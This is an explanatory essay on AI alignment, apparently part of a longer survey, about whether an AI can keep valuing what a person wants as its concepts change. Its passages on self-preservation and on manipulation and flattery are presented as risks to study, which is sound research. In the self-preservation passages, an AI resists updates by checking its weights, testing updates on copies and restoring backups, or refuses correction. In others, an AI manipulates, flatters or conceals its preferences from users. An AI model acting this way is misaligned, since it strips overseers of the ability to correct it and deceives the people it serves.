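Goal-based wanting seems closest to what we mean when we ask what someone wants. But people don't always have a settled goal before we ask. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed pairs of bets to 261 male students in three experiments. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. The students first chose the bet they preferred and later named a price for each bet separately. Often, a student who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

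Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student about his answers to these two bets:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 400 points (35 chances in 36) |
| Lose | 150 points (25 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 chance in 36) |
| Average result | +385 | +386 |
| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| His bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

He was too consistent for this to be carelessness. If he traded on these answers, someone could swap his bet A for bet B, buy B from him for 400 points and then sell him A for 500. He would end up with bet A again and 100 fewer points.

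Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so a large prize pushes the price up. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic report that gamblers in a casino also used different strategies for the two tasks. Results like these have led many psychologists to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than looking up one they already have.

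Which bet the student wanted more depends on how we ask him, so he is a small, real example of the problem with Ella. The same problem affects the sealed note in which Ruth records what she wants before an errand. The note stops anyone from changing her answer later, but her answer may depend on whether she is asked to choose or to name a price. Asking her to explain herself might not help. According to Berridge, people who have to describe their feelings sometimes invent reasons for them, and paying attention to a pleasure can weaken it.

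We shouldn't make too much of this. The two bets are worth almost exactly the same on average, so the student loses very little whichever one he gets. He would presumably prefer 400 points to nothing however anyone phrased the question. Constructed preferences create many borderline cases of wanting, but most of Ruth's errands are clear cases.

### Wanting, welfare and flourishing

A split is the most likely of the three fates for wanting. Psychologists have found separate processes behind it, and at least one of them, goal-based wanting, is still useful for predicting behavior in the way Dennett describes. Abandoning the concept would require the better and equally compact theory that Churchland expected. Forty-five years later, neuroscientists who study motivation still write about wanting, though they now put the word in quotation marks for some kinds of it.

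**Welfare**, meaning how well a person's life is going for her, will probably be partly refined and partly split. Medicine keeps refining the concept of health, which is one part of welfare. Feeling good, another part, is a less secure concept because pleasure and displeasure may not always be conscious. In one experiment Berridge describes, researchers flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly to be noticed. People's mood ratings didn't change, but thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it. Those who had seen angry faces did the opposite. An AI that aimed to improve people's welfare would have to decide whether unconscious pleasure counts. If welfare also includes getting what one wants, the split in the concept of wanting applies to welfare too.

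**Flourishing** seems the least likely of the three to be abandoned. It was never supposed to be a hidden cause of behaviour, so neuroscientists can't discover that no such cause exists. People will have friends, illnesses and skills under any theory of the mind. But saying that someone is flourishing is partly a judgement about which of these things matter, and Churchland points out that new knowledge can change what we value.

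Most people also think that flourishing includes directing one's own life. This part of the concept depends on agency, which Byrnes expects a capable AI to stop believing in. An AI might therefore keep a refined concept of flourishing without that part. It could fill the world with healthy, sociable, well-informed people and see nothing wrong with steering every decision they made.

### Giving people options instead

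An AI might avoid the problem by not trying to work out what people want. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) points out that more health, wealth and knowledge make almost any goal easier to reach. An AI that increased people's power to affect the future would therefore help them whatever their goals were, without needing a detailed model of their values.

Cannell uses a mathematical definition of empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could pass on to the future state of the world. Where every action has a certain result, this comes to:

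**empowerment = log₂(number of different states the person can reach)**

If Ruth can reach eight rooms, her empowerment is 3 bits. An AI that unlocks a door to eight more raises it to 4.

Researchers have tested a version of this in simple simulated worlds. An assistant opened doors for another agent without knowing the agent's goal. It also moved aside to let the agent go down a tunnel to a reward, but only when it could plan far enough ahead. Otherwise it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside has few places to go. People often choose to give up many options, for example by marrying, having a child or joining a monastery.

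Byrnes objected that Cannell had passed too quickly over the fact that an AI can change what people want. Cannell replied that every approach has this difficulty. He accepted that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way for an AI to maximise their options, and compared this to the choices parents face with their children.

### Would any capable mind need the concept?

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Wentworth gave a reason to think manipulation is a real concept after all. He expects any very capable mind to work by breaking problems into smaller ones and passing each to a part of itself, which may break it up further. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over other parts and making them work on it too. If the parts did this freely, the mind could never finish anything complicated. It must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating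 one another, and Wentworth guesses that most capable minds will develop the same one. He admits that his argument doesn't show what this method is.

Byrnes doubted that minds contain parts in this sense. In his example, someone has to leave in ten minutes and wants to look nice, but her wool sweater is wet. A very hot dryer would dry it in time but shrink it. She doesn't solve the problem by ceasing to care how she looks. In his view, this is because no separate part of her has its own goal of drying the sweater. Her whole mind turns to the sweater, while her wish to look nice stays in the background and determines which option she chooses.

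Wentworth answered that the realistic danger is for the sweater to take up all her attention, and that people often get so absorbed in a task that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said people usually notice afterwards and learn from it. Another commenter sided with Wentworth. Someone who needs to buy food may set herself a reminder, but it won't occur to her to make herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more. People seem to limit how they steer their later selves, and we don't know how they do it.

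Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the concept he describes may not be the one Ruth needs. A part of a mind has a definite task, so the other parts can respect it by not interfering with that task. But Ruth is still working out what she wants, and she may ask for advice because she hopes it will change her mind. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants only paperclips. It would resist anyone who tried to change its goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips, but it wouldn't learn from this how to treat someone whose goals are unsettled.

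### Agents as they look from outside

Demski starts from the same intuition as Byrnes but denies that it is a mistake. He calls something a *Vingean agent*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, if an observer can predict its results better than its actions. For example, a beginner watching a chess grandmaster can't guess the next move but is confident about who will win. On this definition, agency depends on what the observer knows, but so does temperature, in a way. Someone who could track every particle in a gas wouldn't need the concept of temperature, yet physicists don't regard temperature as an illusion.

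Byrnes likes the idea but thinks it misses manipulation. Suppose an AI brainwashes someone into wanting paperclips, and she then finds ingenious ways to make them. An observer still can't predict her actions but can predict that they will produce paperclips, so by this definition she is as much an agent as before, even though the AI replaced her goal.

Demski replied with a different test, which he bases on a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Roughly, if a person knew what she was going to believe later, she should believe it now:

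**P(*A*, given that her later probability for *A* will be *r*) = *r***

If Ruth somehow knew that tomorrow she would think rain 70% likely, she should think it 70% likely today. This doesn't hold if she has reason to distrust her later opinions, for example because she will be drunk, will have forgotten the details or will have been talking to a liar. Demski calls a change of mind *legitimate* if it comes about in a way that the person would trust in advance. Most people know that trying heroin would make them want more of it, but they don't want to try it because they don't consider that change legitimate. For the same reason, they wouldn't want to talk to an AI they expected to manipulate them.

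This answers Byrnes better than Vingean agency did. Demski concedes that Vingean agents disappear for an observer with unlimited powers of thought. But his test of legitimacy depends on what Ruth would trust, and her powers of thought stay limited however clever the AI becomes. The test's weakness is that people misjudge what to trust. As one commenter noted, quite a few people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated.

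Byrnes considered "legitimate" a useful word for a complicated set of wishes about how we learn from others, but he didn't think Demski had found a precise concept behind it. Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

### What she would want after thinking it over

We could also define what Ruth wants as what she would conclude if she had unlimited time to think in good conditions. An AI would be advising her if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. This definition would deal with some of the earlier cases, because given time, the student would presumably notice that his prices and choices conflict, and Ruth would decide what to do about cigarettes.

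Byrnes thinks this is worth considering. He prefers it to a stopgap from another researcher, Max Harms, who suggested penalising an AI for any difference between what a person wants and what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. The penalty would discourage an AI from telling people ordinary facts, since facts change what people want.

But he has several doubts about reflection too. A person with unlimited time might go mad. Many people might never arrive at true beliefs, however long they thought. An AI with this goal might also refuse correction today because it predicted that a wiser version of its user would side with it. This is also one of the goals he doesn't know how to install.

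Reflection may also lead to different conclusions depending on what the person thinks about first. One commenter gave the example of someone deciding how much cats matter compared with dogs. Suppose the first experience she has moves her by 1/2 in one direction or the other, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. Without lying, an AI could move her by almost 1 in either direction by showing her only experiences that favour cats or only experiences that favour dogs.

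The commenter was explaining a proposal from the report by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, in which the AI would act only if the person's possible later selves would approve on balance, including those it would have treated differently. In the example, the later selves are spread evenly on both sides of her present view, so their average matches it. But suppose only one powerful experience is available, and it moves her by 1 towards cats. If the selves who had it and the selves who didn't count equally, the average moves by 1/2. Other weights would give other answers, and somebody has to choose them.

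### People manage with the same concepts

Byrnes raises the objection that his argument might seem to apply to people too. They have the same faulty concept of free will, and some of them know it is faulty, yet they help one another and often manage not to manipulate anyone. He grants that a young AI might form the same intuitions for the same reasons, and might do a lot of useful work before those intuitions caused any trouble.

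He is less hopeful about what would happen as the AI improved. When he walks at night, the moon seems to follow him because his visual sense places it much too close. A NASA engineer has the same illusion but can still plot a course to the moon, because she uses a different model for her calculations. Similarly, an AI that became expert at predicting people would probably plan with its expert model. Its concept of manipulation would remain in the old model, where it would have no effect on the plans.

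An AI could also go on disapproving of manipulation while calling everything it did advice. People who are good at influencing others do something similar. They rarely think of themselves as manipulators. They say that they inspire or advise people, and they buy books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Byrnes thinks they can do this because "manipulation" is partly a term of disapproval, which we apply to kinds of influence we already dislike.

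An AI could avoid this by giving people information without caring what they ended up wanting. Byrnes thinks this is close to our ordinary idea of respecting someone. But he also wants AI to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, particularly about the dangers of AI, and doesn't believe it could explain them well unless it cared whether people understood. Because beliefs affect desires, an AI that tries hard to change what people believe is also influencing what they want.

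Some commenters thought people could handle the doubtful cases themselves. A user could tell an AI not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to warn her about anything close to the line. One of them imagined an AI with a slight fondness for pink ponies. If it admitted that it kept describing futures with ponies most attractively, she could tell it to stop. Another replied that an AI that cared enough about ponies would make sure she never thought to ask. The instruction therefore protects her only if the AI wants to follow it more than it wants the ponies.

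The same is true of people. A doctor may know how to frighten a patient into an unnecessary operation, and may not believe in free will, but she has no reason to do it unless she wants something other than the patient's good. A faulty concept of manipulation becomes dangerous when it has to hold back a strong competing goal. Byrnes expects his AI to have strong goals of its own, because he doubts that an AI without them could solve the hardest problems.

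## When the concept changes, does the agent's value follow it?

Suppose an AI learns to value what Ruth wants and then discovers, as psychologists did, that wanting something and enjoying it are separate processes. Training attached a value to one concept, which the AI's world model has now replaced with several, and the AI still has to decide what to do for her.

Turner faced a milder version of this problem, since his robot keeps learning about the world after it comes to value diamonds. He expects the value to last because continued rewards will keep the diamond concept in use, and because the robot will protect what it already values once it can reflect on itself.

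### Whether rewards keep the concept in place

As the robot learns to predict more, it will form more advanced concepts, including some that no person would recognise. One of these might replace "diamond" as the basis of its choices. Turner thinks this is unlikely because choices based on the diamond concept already lead to reward, so training would do little to reinforce a new one.

This shows that new concepts will gain weight slowly, but not that the old one will stay the same. The robot's choice depends on the weight multiplied by the feature's activity, *w* × *x*, and learning to predict can change what makes *x* active without changing *w*. If the "want" feature in Ruth's AI gradually came to respond mostly to cravings, it would keep its full weight, and the AI would value satisfying her cravings even though no one had given it a wrong reward.

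Continued rewards would counteract the altered feature if it led the AI to make choices that its trainers penalised, but only in cases that the trainers present and label correctly. That should be enough for diamonds, because a better theory of carbon leaves almost every stone classified as before, but a better theory of wanting changes the classification of many ordinary cases.

Kwon's comparison of models before and after instruction tuning tested only part of this, because it didn't track the concept of wanting through long reinforcement to see whether the behaviour attached to it changed too. Even a probe that stayed accurate throughout wouldn't be enough to answer the question if researchers retrained it at each stage, because retraining could let it detect the concept again wherever it had moved.

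### Whether the agent would protect its value

Turner's other argument applies once the robot understands its own training. If the robot predicts that the next update will make it care less about diamonds, it will try to avoid the update, because it judges by its present values and expects the change to lead to fewer diamonds. It can do this in ways people can't, by inspecting its own weights, trying an update on an isolated copy of itself, and returning to a backup if its values begin to drift.

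People also resist changes to their desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He also imagines a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament who turns down a meditation workshop because it would leave him at peace with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this resistance a very strong default for a capable AI, but not a certainty, since people often welcome how their desires change with age.

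An agent can only resist a change that it recognises as a loss. The robot can easily recognise that an update making it prefer sapphires would be a loss. But to an AI that values what Ruth wants, learning more psychology looks like a gain, because the AI will understand her better. By the time it finds that "want" covers several things, it can't use its old value to decide which of them to keep, because that value contained no distinction between them.

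Turner lists a related problem with diamonds among his open questions. A robot may start out believing that it is a body in a room and later realise that it is a program running on many servers. If part of what it valued was being near diamonds, it isn't clear what would count as near.

Self-protection also preserves mistakes. If Ruth's AI has come to value things that merely look wanted, it will resist her trainers' attempts to correct it. Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) describes an agent without this resistance. The agent maximises one utility function, *u*, until a planned switch to another, *v*, and it gains nothing by blocking the switch or causing it. Its designers can arrange this by compensating it for the utility it would lose. If it expects 10 units by keeping *u* and 4 by accepting *v*, they credit it with 6 at the switch.

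However, the agent is indifferent only to the updates that its designers programmed it to accept, and ordinary learning can change a concept without a planned switch. The designers would also have to supply *v*, so they would already need to know which new concept should replace the old one.

### What reflection might settle on

Soares doubted that a diamond value would survive reflection, even if the robot tried to protect it. An agent with many shards has to resolve the conflicts among them, and he thought the result would depend heavily on how it did so. He pointed out that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, someone might close that gap by caring more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. He also described a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels slightly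 uneasy about it. We can't tell from the strength of the two feelings which will survive reflection.

Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would oppose any settlement that led to few diamonds. He expects shards to bargain, because they can all do better by cooperating. For example, a robot that stops to admire a nearby diamond may miss its only chance to acquire 100 distant ones, but if it collects the distant ones first, it can do both. A diamond shard and a staple shard could also divide the available materials. Turner thinks mocking rivals is more likely to disappear because it conflicts directly with kindness. He agreed that the process seems sensitive in some ways and wanted a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

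One commenter expected reflection to favour the shards most closely connected with reflective thought, such as those for doing science or gaining power, while an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight would have little influence. Another proposed training the robot on reflection too, by rewarding it when it reflected and decided in favour of diamonds. But by then the robot might know which conclusion its trainers wanted.

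Turner's bargaining works best when the shards favor different outcomes that can coexist. If "what Ruth wants" splits into what she craves and what she endorses, satisfying each may require a different use of the same evening. This conflict is more like the one between mockery and kindness than the one between diamonds and staples.

Nobody knows how to control when an AI starts to reflect, either. Steiner makes this point in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*. An agent that becomes reflective too early will lock in simple goals that its designers didn't intend, while one that does so too late will already have started to exploit flaws in the reward.

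Turner wasn't convinced that there was a single safe period with failure before and after. A commenter who favours shard theory added that his own values still change even though he reflects on them. Steiner answered that what happens in a person needn't happen by default in an AI. He said he would be surprised if the commenter's current experiments could predict when an agent would begin acting to preserve its goals.

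Timing is harder with wants because the AI's understanding of psychology is developing too. If the AI locks in its values before it can tell a craving from a considered wish, it will protect a vague concept and have to interpret it later. If it waits until it can tell them apart, it will also have had longer to learn its graders' habits.

### An app and a music lesson

Suppose Ruth has a free evening, and the AI can either install an addictive game on her phone or book her a music lesson. During training, the AI had a single feature, "want". It now has separate features for how strongly she craves something, how much she will enjoy it, and how far she endorses it (would be glad on reflection to have it). The table shows how the two options score if each of these inherits the value once attached to "want".

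| What inherits the value | App | Music lesson | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 1.0 | 0.3 | App |
| Enjoyment | 0.3 | 0.5 | Lesson |
| Endorsement | 0.1 | 0.9 | Lesson |
| The plain average of all three | 0.47 | 0.57 | Lesson |

Among these four possibilities, the app wins only if craving inherits all the value. It would also win if craving inherited more than about 42% and enjoyment and endorsement split the rest equally.

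The AI's past rewards don't determine how it should divide the value of "want" among craving, enjoyment and endorsement. Suppose training gave "want" a weight of 3, and in every training case Ruth had either all three or none. When she was thirsty, for instance, she craved water, enjoyed it and was glad to have drunk it. The AI could now give the whole weight to craving, give it all to endorsement, or give 1 to each, and any of these divisions would have led to the same choices in training.

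A robot that values diamonds could face the same kind of ambiguity without much harm. Whether it chose to value "the hardest natural gemstone" or "a crystal of six-proton atoms, each bonded to four others", it would keep collecting diamonds. But an AI that values what people want would act differently depending on which concept replaced "want".

Trainers could have taught the AI which cases to treat as wanted by including some that separated the three, such as a cigarette that Ruth craved while trying to quit smoking. But an AI that hadn't yet formed the separate concepts couldn't have attached a separate weight to each. To decide what to do with the app, it needs new rewards or some rule for passing on the old value.

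### Translating the old utility function

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent's goal refers to things that its new model may not contain. He proposed handling this with a rule based on how well the old and new models predict each other. He also considered defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, which would avoid the problem because the possible perceptions stay the same whatever the agent learns. He rejected this because designers care about the world, and an agent might manipulate its own perceptions.

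In his set-up, the agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's utility function, *U*, assigns values only to the old states, so de Blanc looks for a translation, φ, that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old ones. The value of a new state *s* is then an average:

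**new utility of *s* = sum over old states *o* of φ(*o*, given *s*) × *U*(*o*)**

To find φ, he also looks for a translation in the other direction, written here as ψ. The two should allow each model to do the other's work. If the agent starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as if it had used the new model throughout. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the same observations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new:

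**Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)**

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the second table matches the first exactly and grows as the match gets worse. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because the tables in his printed formula have sizes that don't fit together.)

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still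 values only the right-hand end, as we would expect. If it had valued the old third position instead, the new fourth would be worth 1 and the middle about 0.5.

How Ruth's AI translates its old concept of wanting would depend on what that concept predicted well. If it mostly predicted what people reach for, a state in which Ruth craves something without endorsing it will behave much like the old state "she wants it". Suppose φ gives that state an 80% chance of being "wanted" and gives a state in which she endorses something without craving it only 40%. The AI will then choose the app. The rule selects the replacement that best preserves the old predictions, which may not be the one that best serves her.

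De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Thomas Colthurst (2013) made the more basic objection that a correct translation doesn't by itself determine what the agent should value. Suppose a robot believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9 and prefers higher numbers. It then learns there are really 100 positions, ten for each old one. The translated utility function values positions 90 to 99 equally, because they all used to be position 9. But a robot that wants to reach the end of the line would presumably prefer 99 to 90.

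A commenter replied that de Blanc's translations are probabilistic, so the values could change smoothly between positions. That would remove the steps in this example, but Colthurst's point is more general. He proposed choosing among the possible new utility functions using meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's values should be like. For instance, an agent might prefer values that change gradually or that a short program can compute.

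Designers would have to supply these meta-preferences too. An instruction such as "When Ruth's cravings conflict with her considered judgement, follow her judgement" would settle the choice between the app and the lesson. But it is itself a value about people, and reinforcement would have to attach it to the right concepts.

### Rescuing the value

Yudkowsky defends a simpler rule in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. If something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value the new thing in the same way. He imagines people who care about warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He argues that they should go on valuing warmth rather than despair that real heat doesn't exist, because warm water is as warm as it was before, and they now know what its warmth is made of.

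Yudkowsky offers this as advice and doesn't predict that every agent will follow it. He accepts that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that came to care about moving particles. So a desire for consistency won't make an AI carry its value over to the new concept. If an AI learned that nothing in the brain exactly matched our ordinary idea of wanting, it could stop caring about what people want without contradicting itself.

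The advice also becomes less clear when a concept splits. Suppose the same people valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single thing. After learning that these have different causes, they might still value both or change their minds about one. Yudkowsky doesn't give a rule for such cases. He also lists wanting among the concepts that need rescuing, because experiments show that people's preferences can be circular.

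He does suggest imagining that we had always known the truth and asking what we would have grown up valuing. For an AI, this could mean asking what the same rewards would have taught it if it had been able to distinguish craving, enjoyment and endorsement from the beginning. If all three had always occurred together and been equally active, each would have gained a third of the weight, and the AI would choose the lesson over the app by 0.57 to 0.47. But if Ruth's graders had rewarded whatever she visibly reached for, craving might have gained more than 42% of the weight, and the AI would then choose the app. The outcome would still depend on the quality of the original labels.

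### Keeping several meanings open

Armstrong uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept from the situations where an AI learned it to situations where the concept's usual features no longer occur together. The AI can consider several possible meanings, rather than immediately transferring the value to one of them, and be cautious or ask for help when they conflict. The ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") agent that went back for the coin in CoinRun is an early attempt at this.

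A cautious AI might judge each option by its lowest score. The app's lowest score is 0.1 and the lesson's is 0.3, so the AI would choose the lesson. It would also choose a dull walk that scored 0.4 on all three measures over either one. The result depends on the list including the right meanings. If the AI had never thought of endorsement, the app and the lesson would both have a lowest score of 0.3, and it would have no reason to prefer the lesson.

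Byrnes thinks concept extrapolation is the main danger of fixing an AI's values early. He has considered avoiding it by giving an AI a goal that never needs extending. Such a goal would have to stay precise in any future the AI could create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help society withstand other dangerous AIs. He doesn't know of a concept that meets all three conditions. "Diamond" comes fairly close to meeting the first, but it fails the second because Turner's robot kills everyone.

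The AI could ask Ruth to decide what her old wishes should now mean. Her answers would give it evidence about cases its training never covered, which the rules for translating old values can't provide by themselves. But she may ask for the app at midnight and wish the next morning that she had booked the lesson, so the AI would still have to choose which answer to follow.

The AI would also need a reason to take Ruth's answers seriously. Wanting her approval would be a poor reason, because it could lead the AI to flatter or brainwash her. Byrnes thinks an AI that prides itself on being helpful might flatter people too, because most people don't think it's helpful to keep pressing a disagreement. If Ruth's AI thought the app would make her miserable, it might say so once and then drop the matter.

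### How people manage

People revise their picture of the world without losing all their values, so perhaps an AI could copy their method. In *ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) asks how people do this. He starts with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its utility function refers to coins and other everyday objects. When a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because the utility function no longer receives the inputs it needs.

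Wei Dai thinks people have never really faced this crisis. We still divide the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and our values apply to those categories. We treat another person's pain like a label attached to her. When we learn physics, we keep this picture and add a few rules for using the new theory when it helps us make predictions. So we never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. He doesn't think losing faith in God is much of a counterexample, because someone who stops believing keeps the other categories.

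Designers could build an AI in the same way. It could use any model to make predictions, but it would have to express the results in its original concepts before judging them. This would stop its value from disappearing when its science improved. But someone would still have to specify how the new model's predictions translate into the original concepts. And an AI whose original concept of wanting was mostly about what people reach for would keep recommending the app, however much it learned about addiction.

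Wei Dai also doubts that our way of coping will work forever. It depends on the old categories remaining usable, and they may not if people can make vast numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds. There may also be no principled way to translate our values into a more accurate picture of the world, he says, since evolution put our present one together haphazardly. He still hopes that a general method for moving between ontologies could solve many ethical problems at once.

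### Continuing to update or stopping

None of these rules covers whether designers should keep rewarding an AI after its concepts change. Byrnes argued in 2025 that continuing and stopping are both dangerous, and in 2026 he called the problem a dilemma. He assumes the AI has learned its immediate reactions to good and bad from some source of labels. If designers keep updating those reactions, the AI will eventually reach situations where the labels don't match what the designers intended, and it will learn from those labels anyway. If designers stop, the AI will keep learning about the world until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

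Suppose Ruth's AI begins by valuing the app at 0.1 and the lesson at 0.9, in line with what she endorses. The labeler sees only how eagerly she reaches for things, and so labels the app 1.0 and the lesson 0.3. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the AI's value and the label, then after seven updates to each value, the AI still values the lesson slightly more than the app (0.59 to 0.57). After eight, it values the app more (0.61 to 0.56).

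Stopping the updates would prevent this drift, but changes in the AI's concept could still change its behavior. Suppose its designers freeze the weight on "want" at 3, and the AI decides about the app by the same yes/no rule that the rubbish-collecting robot used. The AI will install the app 57% of the time if the feature later comes to track endorsement, and 95% of the time if it comes to track craving.

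Stopping the updates also makes the result harder to predict. The AI's values will depend on which desires it happened to acquire before the updates ended, and these may vary with the order of its training or even the random seed. Byrnes now thinks stopping updates doesn't in itself make an AI kind. He compares the effects to phobias, which can persist for years without any evidence of danger.

He describes a related dilemma about whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If designers don't lock them in, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral progress and may build something that fails when circumstances change.

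For a while, Byrnes rejected every plan he considered because he found both sides of each dilemma unacceptable. He then decided that people would face the same choices about their own future even if nobody could build advanced AI. His tentative answer is to keep updating and mostly not lock values in, since human societies already work this way. He would rely on the AI's own foresight to preserve the values that mattered to it. He also hopes to postpone some of the most disruptive changes by having the AI help people think about the problem before it acts on a large scale. But he admits this may not work for long, because an AI could overturn its own concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy.

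Continuing to update has one clear advantage for Ruth. Once the AI can distinguish craving from endorsement, its trainers can show it the app and the lesson and reward it for choosing the lesson. This wouldn't have been useful while the AI had only one concept for both. The trainers would need to notice that the concept had split before the AI began protecting its own interpretation. They would also need labels from someone who knew how Ruth felt about her evenings some months later, because a grader who watched her only that night would probably reward the app.

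## What does human care for abstract things show about reinforcement?

People already have the kind of values that designers want to give Ruth's AI. They care about strangers, the dead, nations, gods and generations not yet born, and they know most of these only through concepts they have learned. In 2022, Turner and Pope argued that alignment researchers had neglected this evidence. People show that a general intelligence can come to value things in the world, and some process inside the brain must explain how.

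The argument starts from a newborn, who has no concept of a nation or a future generation. Her brain will build these concepts from experience, and her genome can't specify where in the brain they will form. It can encode a way of learning and some fairly simple rewards, such as the taste of sugar. Since many adults care about nations and future generations, simple rewards and learning must be enough to produce that care. A similar process might then lead a network to care about what Ruth wants, without anyone first defining wanting.

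Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI designers to evolution, while Turner and Pope compare them to the genome, which has to set up a learner's rewards before the learner has any concepts. In the AXRP interview with Pope, the host describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with learning within a human lifetime. The argument therefore depends on what people really value, how much the genome contributes, and whether machines are similar enough to people for the same conclusion to apply.

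### Do people value the beneficiary or the feeling?

Someone who gives to a famine appeal may want strangers to eat, or may want to feel generous. William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart tried to separate these motives in a 2007 study. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while money moved from their accounts to a local food bank. Sometimes the women chose whether to give, and sometimes the transfer was mandatory, like a tax.

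A compulsory payment earns the payer no credit for generosity, so it serves as a contrast case, like those in Ruth's errands. Even when payments to a food bank were compulsory, activity rose in areas deep in the brain that also respond when people receive money themselves. Women whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave nearly twice as often as the others when they had the choice. The response was stronger when giving was voluntary, so choosing to give seems to bring additional pleasure.

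Jorge Moll and colleagues reported a similar result in 2006 for more abstract causes. Their 19 volunteers decided whether to support or oppose organisations concerned with issues such as abortion, the death penalty and nuclear power, sometimes at their own expense. Donating activated the same reward pathway as receiving money. It also activated a nearby area that other researchers had linked to social attachment.

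These studies were small. They also recorded values that the volunteers already had, so they can't show how those values formed. A woman's reward areas might respond to the food bank's income because she values feeding people, or because she briefly pictures a hungry child and reacts to the picture.

### Rokia and the oil ponds

Having a picture of someone in need seems to affect how much people give. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for filling in a questionnaire and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift by 40%.

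Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, and it may be weaker than these figures suggest. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the results of many experiments and found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated another experiment from the Rokia paper with 1,004 people and found no effect. Photographs may increase giving more than words do. In 2013, Alexander Genevsky and colleagues scanned people's brains while they decided whether to give to orphans. The participants gave more when they saw a child's photograph instead of a silhouette, and activity in one of the brain's reward areas statistically accounted for the difference.

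A larger number of victims can also make surprisingly little difference. In 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues published a survey about migrating waterbirds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. The researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds, and told each group that the nets would save a different number of birds.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Offer per bird |
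|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

People offered 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that they were reacting to an image of one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, which is the same whatever the number. Other explanations are less damning. People also read in the questionnaire that even the largest number was only about 2% of the bird population, so the three losses may have seemed similarly small. Some may also have offered what they usually give to a good cause, without trying to price each bird.

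Reinforcement could easily produce values like these. A child's kindness usually gets a response from someone in front of her, so features for faces and voices are active when she is rewarded. Nobody rewards her for choosing 200,000 distant birds over 2,000. Turner's trainers had to teach their robot to prefer more diamonds by offering it gambles, and few children are taught the equivalent about birds.

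So people do care about beneficiaries they will never meet, but how much they care depends heavily on what brings those beneficiaries to mind. That fits the definition of a shard as an influence that is active only in some contexts. The same pattern would be a serious weakness in an AI assistant, which might work hard for Ruth when she sends it a photograph of her broken window but do little about a leak she hasn't noticed.

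### When people find out they were wrong

Ruth's AI also needs a value that survives changes in its understanding. Turner and Pope credit people with such values because they can learn that animals are made of cells and still love their dogs. More disruptive discoveries are better tests of whether a value survives.

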